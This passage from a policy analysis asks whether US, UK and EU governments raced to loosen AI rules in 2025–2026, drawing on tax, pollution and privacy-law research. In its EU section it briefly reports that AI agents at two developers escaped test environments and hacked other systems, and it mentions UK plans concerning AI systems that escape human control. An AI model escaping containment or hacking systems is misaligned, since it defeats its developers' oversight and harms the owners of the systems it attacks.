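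The senators were also considering whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). They disagreed over who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Industry had some influence on the bill, since one of Reuters' sources, a lobbyist, took part in the talks.

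Cruz's role is surprising because in 2025 he had tried to deny broadband money to states that restricted AI companies. But he still wanted to pre-empt state AI laws, which the draft would also have done. In June, another draft, by Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had proposed pre-empting state laws for three years. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

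Such a bill could tighten or loosen the rules, depending on which state laws it replaces. A power to block releases goes well beyond anything in SB 53. But if Congress weakened that power and kept the pre-emption, developers could end up with fewer duties in California and New York than they have now.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own bill. In *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, Solender (2026) treated this as a sign of alarm in both parties. By the end of September, however, the bipartisan safety talks in the Senate had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators would even introduce a bill before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

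### Britain's measures of October 2026

Britain announced its own response on 12 October, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The firmest measure was to extend two pilot projects that had used AI to find and fix more than 1,000 possible weaknesses in government systems. Ministers also began planning for a major incident involving AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks with little supervision, because it could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually prepare for.

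The legal proposals were more tentative and created no immediate duties. Ministers promised to "explore" strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament, to protect hospitals and utilities from AI risks, including systems that escape human control. They also promised to look at how companies could report near misses, in which an AI system could have caused serious harm but did not.

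In a speech the same day, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but treated expertise as equally important. He compared AI with the cotton mills of the industrial revolution, where early laws to protect children achieved little until Parliament created a factory inspectorate in 1833. The comparison doesn't entirely support his case, because AISI, which he praised as Britain's source of expertise, had no laws to enforce, unlike the factory inspectors.

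That month the government proposed an amendment on inspecting and testing AI companies worldwide, which would partly fill the gap if Parliament passed it. In the meantime, AISI still depended on developers' goodwill, as the Commons business committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November.

The Trump administration had withdrawn its request about AISI by 11 October, according to the Telegraph, but the request had shown how fragile voluntary access was. On 12 October the Cabinet Office announced that AISI was testing the latest models, after work with developers "and the US Government". Jonathan Reynolds warned in December that a British law might lead developers to withhold frontier models from the country. But in the one reported attempt to restrict access, the pressure came from Washington, even though Britain had passed no such law.

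### The Commission's new powers

The European Commission gained enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate the models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their developers, as The Next Web explained in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). For a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the largest fine would be €600 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. The omnibus had strengthened these powers a week earlier and added bans, starting in December, on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material.

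By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Both had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

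The Commission may find it difficult to win such a case. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers work on a model before it goes on sale, which is when these incidents happened. If they are right, the Commission can police the models sold in Europe but not the experiments most likely to go wrong. A planned investigation may also never lead to a fine. Still, the choice of two leading American AI companies for its first cases suggests that avoiding trouble with Washington was not the Commission's overriding priority.

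### Whether fear outweighed the race

A government can tighten its rules while still competing. In the worked example, a country followed its rival to light rules because it valued strict rules at 5 and would have lost 7 by being the only one to keep them. Suppose a serious incident raises the value it places on strict rules to 8. The country now gets 11 from being strict alone and 10 from matching its rival, so it tightens its rules even though the loss from competition is still 7.

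Two changes since 2025 seem to explain the timing of Trump's June order better than any rival's rules do: the models' ability to hack and the companies' own reports of what their models had done. The order did not mention any other country's AI rules, so Trump had apparently not been waiting for Beijing to act. The contest with China had not eased. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing for a July meeting on AI cooperation, focused mainly on the gap between the two countries. In September they agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump said he had not wanted to do more with China because America was ahead.

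The administration still wanted light rules abroad. On 2 September it persuaded all G20 members, which include Britain, China and the EU, to endorse guidelines that discourage new regulatory bodies for AI, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, but officials who had come to believe in strict regulation would not have promoted them. The shift at home was therefore probably a reaction to particular dangers.

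America's lead over China cannot alone explain why it tightened its rules. A country with a comfortable lead loses little by giving some of it up, and if that were America's reason, it would loosen the rules again if China drew close. But American leaders were just as sure of their lead in 2025, when they were loosening the rules, and in May Trump cited it as a reason to refuse the order. A lead also cannot explain why the EU kept its rules on general-purpose models, because its own developers were behind.

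Critics can reasonably object that voluntary review is weak regulation. Neither the June order nor the accord forced developers to do anything, and the reporting demand had no stated penalty. A government competing to regulate less might still choose these measures, because they give it information and reassure voters without slowing its companies much. The American measures of 2026 show that security fears could change federal policy, but not that Washington was willing to put its companies at a real competitive disadvantage. California and the EU provide better evidence that governments would accept such a disadvantage. Their rules carry fines and had survived for at least 11 months by December 2026. New York's rules had not yet taken effect.

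The British case gives some support to the idea that governments were competing to regulate less. Ministers announced their measures four months after Trump's June order, three days after his task force demanded incident reports, and one day after the news that AISI had regained access to American models. A government that tightens its rules only after its competitors do may have held back earlier for fear of being stricter than them. That would fit the February 2025 reports that ministers delayed the AI bill because they were afraid of discouraging American companies.

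But the same incidents alarmed both governments, and governments responding to a common shock often act within weeks of each other. Britain also had a prime minister who had been in office for less than three months. And the British amendment, with its power to inspect foreign companies, went further than anything the Trump administration had adopted, which would be odd if Britain were only keeping pace. If the American task force lets its reporting demand fade after February 2027 and Britain keeps its amendment, shared alarm will look like the better explanation. If Britain drops the amendment too, it was probably following Washington.

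## Whether investment follows lighter rules, and whether governments follow each other

The idea of a race to the bottom assumes that investment moves to places with lighter rules and that governments change their own rules when their rivals do. Economists have tested both claims with years of data on tax, pollution and privacy law. Much less data exists for AI, but the older studies give some idea of what to expect and of how easily governments can seem to be competing when they change their rules at the same time by coincidence.

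### What decides where data centres go

Companies respond to tax. *Base erosion, profit shifting and developing countries* (Crivelli, De Mooij and Keen, 2015) cites a review of earlier research suggesting that a country that cuts its effective tax rate by 10 percentage points will eventually have over 30% more foreign direct investment. The evidence on regulation is weaker. *Assessing State Susceptibility to Environmental Regulatory Competition* (Konisky, 2007) notes that early American research found little sign that factories avoided states with strict pollution rules, while later studies found that they did, other things being equal. It adds that following these rules usually costs little compared with a factory's other expenses, and that firms with a lot of money tied up in a plant can't credibly threaten to leave. A data centre's owner is in a similar position, since it can choose among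 many countries before construction but can't easily move afterwards.

Electricity matters far more to that choice than most AI rules do. Suppose power costs £50 more per megawatt-hour in one country than in another. A 100-megawatt data centre running all year would pay

100 × 8,760 hours × £50 = about £44 million

more each year in the expensive country. By comparison, the 5,000 hours of work a year expected from Biden's planned reporting rule would cost all the affected companies together £500,000 at £100 an hour. The price gap here is invented, but Britain does have some of the highest energy costs in Europe, according to Data Centre Review's *OpenAI puts Stargate UK on pause, cites ‘high energy costs’*.

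Stargate UK, the project in that headline, is the clearest case of an AI company blaming regulation for a decision not to build. OpenAI announced it in September 2025, when Britain and the United States signed the Tech Prosperity Deal. OpenAI and its partners, Nvidia and the data centre builder Nscale, planned to install 8,000 graphics processors, the chips that train and run most AI models, at sites in north-east England, and possibly 31,000 later, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026). OpenAI paused the project on 9 April 2026 without saying when it might resume. It said it would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" made long-term investment possible, according to a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026).

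OpenAI did not say which regulation it meant. The Next Web and Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* pointed to copyright. TechRadar's *OpenAI halts £31 billion Stargate UK project over rising energy costs* suggested the company might have been unhappy that the government retreated from its copyright proposals after protests from artists including Elton John and Dua Lipa. The £31 billion in that headline seems to be the total that several companies had pledged to Britain, not the cost of this project. If copyright was the problem, OpenAI was complaining that Britain had failed to loosen a rule, and ministers had put British artists ahead of a large foreign investor.

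Copyright is also one of the few rules that a developer can partly escape by moving, because British law covers copying done in Britain. A developer that trains its models in California and sells them in London is in a stronger legal position than one that trains them in Northumberland, so competition for investment could plausibly put pressure on copyright law. The AI bill is different, since ministers had been delaying it for over a year by April 2026 and the delay did not save Stargate UK.

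OpenAI had its own reasons to pull back. Bloomberg reported that the company was restraining its spending before a stock market listing. Data Centre Review reported that a month earlier OpenAI had reorganised its Stargate team to rent more servers from cloud companies and build fewer data centres itself. A company that wants to spend less would naturally prefer to blame the host country's electricity prices and laws, especially if complaining might get them changed.

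Britain's next setback was over grid power, not AI regulation. In October 2026 Microsoft dropped its plan to be the main customer for an Nscale data centre in Essex, which was to house Britain's largest AI supercomputer. Microsoft had learned that the site might not get enough grid power until the early to mid-2030s, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Abandons UK AI Supercomputer As Grid Struggles to Keep Up* (2026), which summarises a report in The Register. Collins (2026), in *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center*, noted that Nscale had announced no other customer for the site.

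The shortage of grid connections goes well beyond Essex. In July 2026 the energy regulator, Ofgem, counted about 315 data centre projects waiting to be connected in Great Britain, with requests totalling 73 gigawatts. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large power station. Only about 2 gigawatts of data centres already had a connection, according to *Britain's data centre boom is a queue* (Anthony at GridteamAI, 2026). Many of the waiting projects are probably speculative. But even if only a tenth of the requested capacity is serious, it is several times what Britain has connected so far, so relaxing AI rules would mostly make the queue longer.

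### The pledges made in Paris

At the Paris summit in February 2025, Macron announced about €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and the European Commission launched InvestAI, which aimed to raise €200 billion across the EU. The French figure is the sum of promises by companies and investment funds to spend over several years, while the European one is a target for public and private money combined. Neither France nor the Commission seems to have published a running total of what has been built, so it is hard to say how much of either sum has turned into working data centres. Such promises can weaken quickly, as in Britain, where OpenAI paused its project less than seven months after announcing it.

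The French pledges, though only statements of intent, are some evidence against the theory that investors avoid strict AI rules. France was already bound by the AI Act, which the Commission did not propose to loosen until nine months later. Britain had no comparable law, yet it lost its two best-known projects at least partly because of electricity. France gets most of its electricity from nuclear plants, and Macron was promising faster permits.

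The pledges don't prove that the Act did no harm, because France might have attracted more without it. The investors in Paris also heard Macron and von der Leyen promise simpler rules, so they may have expected the Act to be relaxed. But the Act puts no special burden on data centres, so investors who understood it and cared about power and permits would probably have made similar pledges.

### Venture capital after the EU's privacy law

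Start-ups use much less electricity than data centres and depend more on investors' confidence, so regulation could matter more to them. The best-known evidence concerns the GDPR, the privacy law that the EU adopted in April 2016 and began to enforce in May 2018. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman studied its effects in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2021).

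They compared investment in European technology start-ups with investment in those in the US and the rest of the world, before and after the law took effect. A worldwide boom or slump would affect all three groups, so a change in the gap between Europe and the others is better evidence of the law's effect than a fall in Europe alone. The figures came from two commercial databases, Crunchbase and VentureXpert, and ran from more than two years before the law to almost a year after, according to INFORMS, the journal's publisher.

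European start-ups did worse than others in the number of deals and the money they raised. The effect was strongest for new companies, those that rely on data, and those that sell to consumers. The effect was much smaller between 2016 and 2018, when investors knew the law was coming but companies did not yet have to obey it.

All versions of the study found that GDPR reduced investment, but their estimates of the size of the effect vary. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) had only a few months of data from after the law took effect. ITIF, an American think tank, reports that version's estimate as 18% fewer deals in *Venture capital invested in EU technology firms has fallen* (2018). A later press release on PR Newswire reported 26.1% fewer deals a month and 33.8% less money per deal. If both figures are right, total investment was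 about half of what it would otherwise have been (0.739 × 0.662 = 0.49). AdExchanger's *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished in the Wake of GDPR* put the drop in the published version at 36%.

The comparison can also exaggerate Europe's loss. Suppose Europe and America each have 100 deals a month, and the law leads investors to move five deals from Europe to America. Europe has lost 5% of its deals, but its 95 deals are now almost 10% below America's 105. If money did move in this way, the competition for investment was still real. The study also covers less than a year of enforcement, when companies and investors were least sure what the law required. Data Catalyst, the group behind the press release, helped to fund Wagman's work, which is a reason to look for confirmation from other researchers but not to dismiss the result.

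A follow-up study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), found that after the GDPR, American investors were less likely to lead a group of investors in a European start-up or to invest in one alone. The lead investor usually does most of the work of judging a company and organising its funding, so Europe may have lost some of that help as well as money. The lead investors in completed deals were also closer to the start-ups they backed.

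The GDPR, like the AI Act, covers anyone who serves customers in Europe, so these results support the argument that strict rules burden a region's own young companies even if nobody relocates. They don't show that loosening a rule brings investment back, since investors would have to believe the looser rule would last.

No comparable study of the AI Act seems to exist, and it is too early for a good one. The high-risk rules will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and the privacy study found that most of the effect came after enforcement began. A researcher could use the postponement as a test by comparing European start-ups that make hiring or credit software, which gained 16 months, with European AI start-ups whose products are not high-risk. If the Act was deterring investors, funding for the first group should have improved relative to the second after November 2025.

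### Measuring how governments respond

Economists describe the second claim, that governments respond to each other, with a reaction function. It gives the policy one government will choose for each policy its rivals might choose. Suppose two countries score the strictness of their AI rules from 0 to 10, and each follows the formula

*own strictness = 3 + 0.5 × rival's strictness.*

Both countries settle at 6, because 3 + 0.5 × 6 = 6. Then the first country elects a government that prefers lighter rules, and the 3 in its formula falls to 1.5. It immediately cuts its strictness to 4.5. The second country responds by moving to 5.25, the first cuts again to about 4.1, and they end up at 4 and 5. The election alone lowered the first country's strictness by 1.5 points, but its total drop is 2 points, and the second country's strictness drops by 1 even though its own politics didn't change.

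The number to estimate is the 0.5, called the slope. If the slope were zero, the second country would have ignored the election and stayed at 6, and if it were one, the country would match every change in its rival's rules. A positive slope doesn't by itself show a race to the bottom, because under the same formula the second country also tightens its rules when the first does. In a race to the bottom, a government should follow rivals that are laxer than itself and ignore those that are stricter.

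The slope is hard to estimate for two reasons. First, each government influences the other, so it is unclear which is responding. Researchers often deal with this by predicting rivals' policies from facts such as the rivals' population and income, which should not directly affect the first government's choice. Second, both governments may be responding to the same event. If missing technical standards led both countries to cut their strictness by a point in the same year, the data would look the same as if one had followed the other.

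### Corporate tax

The most influential international study of this kind, *Do countries compete over corporate tax rates?* (Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano, 2008), examined company taxes in 21 wealthy countries between 1982 and 1999. It found that countries competed over both the headline tax rate, which affects where multinational firms report their profits, and the effective tax on an additional investment, which affects where firms put factories and machines. According to Crivelli and colleagues, when other countries cut their headline rates by 10 percentage points, a country cut its own by 7 on average.

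An earlier version of the study, *Do Countries Compete over Corporate Tax Rates?* (Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano, 2002), found that countries with above-average tax rates responded more to cuts elsewhere. When the average rate elsewhere fell by one point, a country with an above-average rate would eventually cut its own by about 1.6 points, bringing it closer to the average. A country with a below-average rate would cut its own by almost 0.6 points. If AI rules worked in the same way, the EU should be the most sensitive of the three governments to what the others do, because it has the most AI law that could drive business away.

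Tax rates might have fallen together for other reasons, such as a fashion for free-market economics. Devereux and colleagues tested this by comparing countries with and without capital controls, which are legal limits on moving money across borders. A government with such controls has less need to worry about capital leaving, but it can be influenced by the same economic ideas as other governments. The researchers found that only countries without controls responded to each other, and that the removal of controls explained almost all of the fall in the tax rates their model predicted. That points to competition more than to fashion, although countries that drop capital controls may also be the ones most drawn to free-market ideas.

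Researchers usually guard against common shocks by controlling for anything that affected every country in a given year. Devereux and colleagues could not do this, because they compared each country with the average of all the others, and that average is nearly the same for every country in any one year. Instead, they allowed each country its own long-term trend. Devereux and Loretz (2012) warn in their review of the field, *What do we know about corporate tax competition?*, that without the yearly adjustment, researchers may mistake a common shock for a response to rivals. They also describe a later study by Michael Overesch and Johannes Rincke, who gave more weight to nearby countries. Each country then had a different set of rivals, which made the yearly adjustment possible, and the long-run response was very similar to the one Devereux and colleagues had found.

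Tax is therefore a fairly convincing example of governments competing to set lower rates. But headline rates mostly fell in those years, so the data are little help in judging whether governments would also follow each other in raising them. Devereux and Loretz also found that the leading country was not always the one theorists expected. An early study suggested that European countries followed the United States after its 1986 tax reform, while later studies found that competition was strongest within the EU and that small member states drove much of it. Testing whether Europe's AI policy followed Washington's therefore requires at least checking what other European governments were asking for.

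### Pollution rules in American states

Environmental enforcement is a closer comparison to AI regulation, but the research on it is less clear-cut. Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, examined how American states enforced federal laws on air pollution, water pollution and hazardous waste between 1985 and 2000. The laws apply nationwide, but the states do most of the inspecting and punishing, so a state that wants to attract industry can quietly inspect less. Konisky found clear evidence that states responded to the enforcement practices of the states they compete with for investment. He did not find the one-sided pattern that a race to the bottom requires, because states followed their competitors in tightening enforcement as well as relaxing it, even though tightening risked losing business.

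In his companion paper, he used the same data to examine which states respond most to their competitors' enforcement. He measured enforcement by inspections and penalties per regulated site, and treated states in the same economic region as competitors. In theory, small states, slow-growing states, and states whose industries can easily move should respond most. Small states did respond more in three of his six comparisons, where a 10% change in their competitors' enforcement went with a 7% to 14% change in their own, in the same direction. In the other three, the larger states responded.

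The strongest evidence against the race model comes from comparing states by how easily their industries could move. States with the most mobile industries showed no response to their competitors in any of the six comparisons, while those with the least mobile industries responded in five. Fear of losing factories should have produced the opposite pattern. States may be copying their neighbours' methods or reacting to the same regional news. Konisky allowed for national changes in each year, but a regional influence is harder to rule out.

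Almost half of the senior state environmental officials whom Konisky surveyed nevertheless thought that enforcement was an important factor in where companies put new plants. The survey was part of his doctoral thesis, *Regulatory competition and the politics of environmental enforcement* (Konisky, 2006), which also found that some states weakened enforcement in response to competition and others strengthened it. Governments can compete over a rule that hardly affects investors if officials think investors care about it.

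Woods (2006), in *Interstate Competition and Environmental Regulation*, found the pattern that Konisky did not. States changed how they enforced surface-mining rules when their enforcement was stricter than their competitors', but not when it was laxer. Konisky and Woods later found race-like responses too. By contrast, Konisky describes a study by Per Fredriksson and Daniel Millimet, who measured what manufacturers spent on controlling pollution. They found that states reacted to changes in stricter states but not in laxer ones, which would be a race to the top.

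A more recent study, *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?* (Woods, 2021), is the closest parallel to the AI decisions of 2025 because it examines laws rather than enforcement. Many US states have passed laws that forbid their environmental agencies to regulate pollution more strictly than federal law requires. Woods traced when each state adopted such a law and how broad it was. He found that states were influenced by their immediate neighbours' policies and by costs in a wider group of states with similar economies, and concluded that this supported the idea of a race to the bottom.

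Together, these studies make it likely that governments pay attention to each other's AI rules, but they don't settle whether this makes the rules looser or stricter. Tax rates fell, while environmental enforcement became stricter in some cases and looser in others, depending on the period and on what the researchers measured. A government's decision to loosen its AI rules soon after a rival did is therefore weak evidence of a race, unless there is also some sign that it would not have tightened them if the rival had tightened its own.

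### What a study of AI rules would need

A statistical test of whether governments follow each other first needs enough observations. The 2002 version of the tax study had 357, from 21 countries over 17 years, and Konisky's study had 752 for air pollution alone. The United States, Britain and the EU in 2025 and 2026 provide only six. With so few, adjusting for shocks common to all three in each year would remove almost all the variation in policy, because all three governments loosened their policies in the same year.

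Strictness is also harder to measure than a tax rate. AGORA and similar collections classify AI laws by what they cover, but counting laws can mislead because a new law can loosen the rules, as Colorado's did when it replaced the state's AI Act in 2026. The tax researchers offer a better method, which is to calculate the tax due on one standard hypothetical investment under each country's rules. Someone could do the same for AI with a few imaginary companies, such as a start-up selling hiring software and a developer training a frontier model, and estimate the hours of compliance work and the largest fine each would face in every jurisdiction and year. Devereux and Loretz warn against measuring tax rules by results such as revenue, which governments don't choose directly. For the same reason, the number of AI companies in a country would be a poor measure of how strict it is.

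To separate competition from imitation, researchers would need a comparison like the one between countries with and without capital controls. They could compare rules on products with rules on local activity. If governments match their rivals' tax breaks and permits for data centres but not their rules on hiring software, they are probably competing for investment. If they copy both equally, imitation or lobbying is more likely. To detect strategic rivalry, researchers would have to test whether governments respond more to the countries closest to them in AI ability than to the places where their companies might relocate.

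No existing dataset seems to meet all these conditions. The American states come closest, since all 50 share a legal system and dozens have considered AI bills. But Colorado passed its broad law only in 2024, and most of the major state laws have only just taken effect or are not yet in force. Since 2025 the federal government has also been pressing all the states to regulate less. A researcher might use the broadband money to account for that pressure, because the states with the most money to lose should have been the quickest to give way. If they were, and neighbours with little at stake did not follow them, the cause would be federal coercion rather than competition between states.

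## The cases compared

The table applies the five tests to the six main decisions and gives the best-fitting explanation for each. Several of the decisions had more than one cause.

| Decision | Kind of loosening | Order of events | What officials wrote or said | Could companies escape the rule by moving? | Later policy | Domestic reason to change | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
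| US revocation of Biden's order, January 2025 | Repeal, mostly of duties not yet in force | After the first delay to Britain's bill, before the other decisions | Named no foreign AI rule | Not easily | More loosening, then voluntary reviews in 2026 | New president who had promised it | Domestic politics |
| EU withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive, February 2025 | Non-adoption | Three weeks after the revocation, but prospects already poor | No agreement in sight | Not if they sold in Europe | AI Act postponed, some bans added | New commissioners with new priorities | The Commission's drive to simplify rules |
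| Renaming of Britain's AISI, February 2025 | Relabelling | 25 days after the revocation | A line on free speech that suited Washington | No rule to escape | Testing continued | Little, with the same party in office | A cheap gesture to Washington and to voters worried about crime |
| Britain's postponed AI bill, 2024 to 2026 | Non-adoption | First delay came between Trump's election and the revocation | Unnamed sources feared losing investment, and a minister later feared losing models | No, but they could withhold models | More delays, then proposed inspection powers | Need for growth, but the same party in office | Fear of acting alone, combined with the search for growth |
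| US Action Plan and campaign against state laws, 2025 | Attempted repeal of state laws | Before the EU's proposal, after states began to legislate | A race with China, with no estimate of any delay | Not if they sold in those states | Missed deadlines, then voluntary security measures | Ideology, and companies asking for relief | Domestic politics and industry demand |
| EU Digital Omnibus on AI, proposed November 2025 | Mostly postponement, some repeal | Ten months after the revocation, 14 months after Draghi's report | Late standards and competitiveness, with no rival named | Developers no, some users of AI yes | Final law added bans and inspection powers | Same Commission president, new priorities since 2024 | Late standards, widened by the drive to simplify |

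### The disputed entries

The revocation looks like the clearest case, but David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, defended it with an argument that fits a race to regulate less. On 27 January 2025, a week after Trump revoked Biden's order, Sacks wrote that the Chinese developer DeepSeek's success had proved Trump right. In a post quoted by Abiri, he complained that Biden had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same", which is an argument for loosening rules because a rival's are looser. But Trump had promised the revocation 13 months earlier, long before DeepSeek's success. Sacks was also partly wrong about China, which had required security assessments of public chatbots since 2023. According to Abiri, regulators held back Baidu's ERNIE Bot for about six months.

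The British bill is the hardest case to judge. Ministers may have feared losing investment, losing access to models, or provoking Washington. The last is the least likely, because American officials complained publicly about Britain's digital tax and online safety law, not about the bill. Abiri, who opposes deregulation, cites the bill's delay as an example of a legitimate worry that overly prescriptive rules might scare off investors. If that was the ministers' worry, they could have addressed it with the simpler, narrow version of the bill that they abandoned.

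Commentators disagree most about the EU. A week after the Commission withdrew its liability proposal, a Verfassungsblog post (2025) asked whether the Commission was following the American agenda. *AI deregulation sweeps both sides of the Atlantic*, from the German political foundation Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, describes the United States and the EU as competing for AI investment. *Thrown under the omnibus*, from the foreign policy think tank ECFR, argues that the EU was appeasing the United States. EU representatives presented the omnibus to their American counterparts on 24 November 2025, but Commerce Secretary Lutnick dismissed it and asked for weaker laws on platforms and competition. Teresa Ribera, a Commission vice-president, called his offer "blackmail".

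World Commerce Review's *Europe’s regulatory double bind* concludes that public sources cannot show how much American pressure mattered compared with the practical problems of applying the AI Act. That is a little too cautious. Exact weights are impossible, but the campaign for simpler rules began before Trump's election, and the standards really were late. The article also reports that in April 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, blamed the EU's Digital Markets Act for "90 percent of issues" in cooperation on AI. He probably would not have singled out a competition law if Washington had mainly wanted a weaker AI Act.

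CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading?*, written while the omnibus was still a proposal, warned that American pressure could push Brussels to loosen its rules further. Parliament and the member states instead added bans and stronger inspection powers to the AI Act. A wish to appease Washington may better explain the Commission's separate privacy proposals, since they would make it easier to train AI on Europeans' personal data and Vance had criticised the EU's privacy law by name.

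### What the decisions share and where they differ

Officials in all three places said lighter rules would make their economies more competitive, but they meant different things. Trump wanted the United States to stay ahead of its rivals. Labour wanted foreign companies to build and hire in Britain, while the Commission mostly wanted to cut costs for companies already in Europe. The three governments were therefore competing for the same thing less than their similar language suggests.

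OpenAI and Google also asked Washington to override state laws, and a trade association that includes large American technology firms asked Brussels for a delay. When an industry lobbies several governments at once, it can lead them to adopt similar laws even if no government is watching another.

All three governments were new, which also helps explain why they changed their AI policy in the same year. Labour took office in July 2024, the new Commission in December 2024 and Trump in January 2025, and new governments tend to announce their plans early.

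The United States and the EU loosened different kinds of rules. Biden's reporting duty applied to developers of frontier models, and its nearest European equivalent is the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. Those duties began on schedule in August 2025, although the Commission should have loosened them if it was matching Trump. It instead proposed postponing rules on uses of AI such as hiring and credit, for which the United States had no general federal law. The nearest American equivalent, Colorado's law, was still due to take effect when the Commission made its proposal.

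The governments also loosened their policies to different degrees. Trump revoked Biden's order, while the EU postponed its high-risk rules. A 16-month delay matters little to a company planning a factory or office that will last 20 years, so postponing rules is a weak way to compete for investment. Britain's approach was hardly more attractive to investors, because ministers kept saying that they might still introduce a law.

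### Whether the American move made strictness more expensive

Trump may have acted for domestic reasons but still given other governments more to lose by keeping strict rules. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, who study how governments and companies behave strategically over AI rules, made this argument in 2025, saying that Trump's January order on AI encouraged companies to move to the United States and raised the stakes for countries with stricter rules. This resembles the row of the worked example in which a new government puts no value on strict rules and its rival loosens its own to avoid being the only strict one.

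The revocation alone cannot have made staying strict much less attractive to other governments, because Biden's planned reporting rule would have cost developers so little that dropping it gave American ones almost no advantage. Trump's election probably mattered more, because it changed what other governments expected the US to do. In the worked example, a government that sees a 30% chance of its rival loosening gets an average payoff of 12.9 from staying strict and 12.1 from loosening. If its estimate rises to 90%, it gets 8.7 from staying strict and 10.3 from loosening, so it loosens before its rival has done anything.

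American policy could also affect Britain's bill by changing how much it would cost developers to comply. For example, a developer that earns £80 million a year in Britain would withdraw if a British testing law cost it £100 million a year. But if the United States required nearly the same tests, the developer would already have done most of the work, and the British law might add only £10 million to its costs, in which case it would stay. Biden never made such tests compulsory, but before November 2024 British ministers could hope that the United States eventually would. Trump's victory made that much less likely.

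The dates in Britain fit this account fairly well, since the bill was expected by Christmas and missed that date a few weeks after the American election. But Labour had already stopped short of a firm commitment that July, when Biden was president and it was unclear who would win the election. If Trump had lost, Labour would have had more reason to pass the bill, but might well have delayed it anyway.

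The mixed explanation fits the EU less well. Draghi had already called for lighter regulation, and the standards would have been late whoever was US president. The EU market is also too large for most developers to give up, so the EU loses less than the UK by being strict alone. In the worked example, a country that loses only 3 by being the only strict one keeps its rules, much as the EU kept its rules on general-purpose models. The American repeal may have encouraged critics of the AI Act, but some delay was likely even without it.

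### How scholars and commentators read the turn

Abiri fears that countries will keep loosening their rules to get ahead of one another until all of them are less safe. He argues that a lead in AI does not last, citing a chatbot ranking in which the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. He also argues that rules need not slow companies down, citing a British scheme for testing financial products under a regulator's supervision, which cut the average time to get approval by 40%.

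His evidence on speed is mixed. Companies that join such a scheme may be better prepared than the rest, and the six-month wait for Baidu's chatbot shows that a review can cause serious delay. But the American case supports him in one respect, because the US government never published an estimate of how much any rule had slowed its developers. Anthropic's Mythos model also supports his argument that being first does not make a country safer. An American company built it first, and US officials then worried that its hacking skills could harm American hospitals and banks.

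The decisions do not support his broader claim that countries were loosening AI policy in response to each other. The US added safety measures in 2026 while its rivalry with China continued, and the EU kept its rules on the most capable models even though its own developers were behind.

Lancieri and colleagues pay more attention to companies. In the model developed in *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025), a government decides whether to regulate, and companies then decide whether to comply with the rules or evade them. The government can tolerate evasion or enforce its law more aggressively, and companies can respond by leaving the market. They can also play governments off against one another, or capture a regulator, getting it to serve their interests instead of the public's.

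Companies can't escape a law like the EU's by moving, because it covers everyone who sells there. But if many governments pass such laws with different rules, companies have to adapt their products to each market or stay out of some. Lancieri and colleagues expected this fragmentation to prevail over a common global standard, although they worried that companies might persuade governments everywhere to adopt light rules.

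Their model depends on companies being able to make believable threats. The threat to withhold a product worried British ministers, but there is much less evidence that developers would relocate to escape an AI rule. Capture also explains only part of what happened, since European industry got the delay it wanted but did not control the final law. In 2025 the three governments seemed to be converging on lighter rules, as Lancieri and colleagues had feared. By late 2026, American reviews were still voluntary while the EU could fine developers, so the rules were better described as fragmented.

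Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argues in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) that strict laws are not the reason Europe trails the United States in technology, and she doubts that loosening them would help it catch up. The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025) summarises the causes she proposes instead: differences between member states divide the European market, start-ups depend on cautious banks because venture capital is scarce, bankruptcy law and cultural attitudes make business failure damaging, and immigration rules keep out skilled workers. The Next Web's *Europe is dismantling its own rulebook to compete with America* applied her argument to the omnibus in April 2026 and concluded that the Commission was addressing the wrong problem.

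The small savings that the Commission expected from the omnibus support Bradford's argument, as do the electricity problems that hit Britain's two best-known data centre projects even though Britain had no general AI law. But she accepts that rules sometimes impede innovation, and the research on EU privacy law found a substantial fall in venture funding for European start-ups. Regulation may be the easiest cause to change, even if it is a small one. The EU took eight months to postpone part of the AI Act, whereas building a single European capital market would take many years. Bradford's argument also concerns whether lighter rules work, and a government can still compete by loosening rules in the mistaken belief that this will attract companies.

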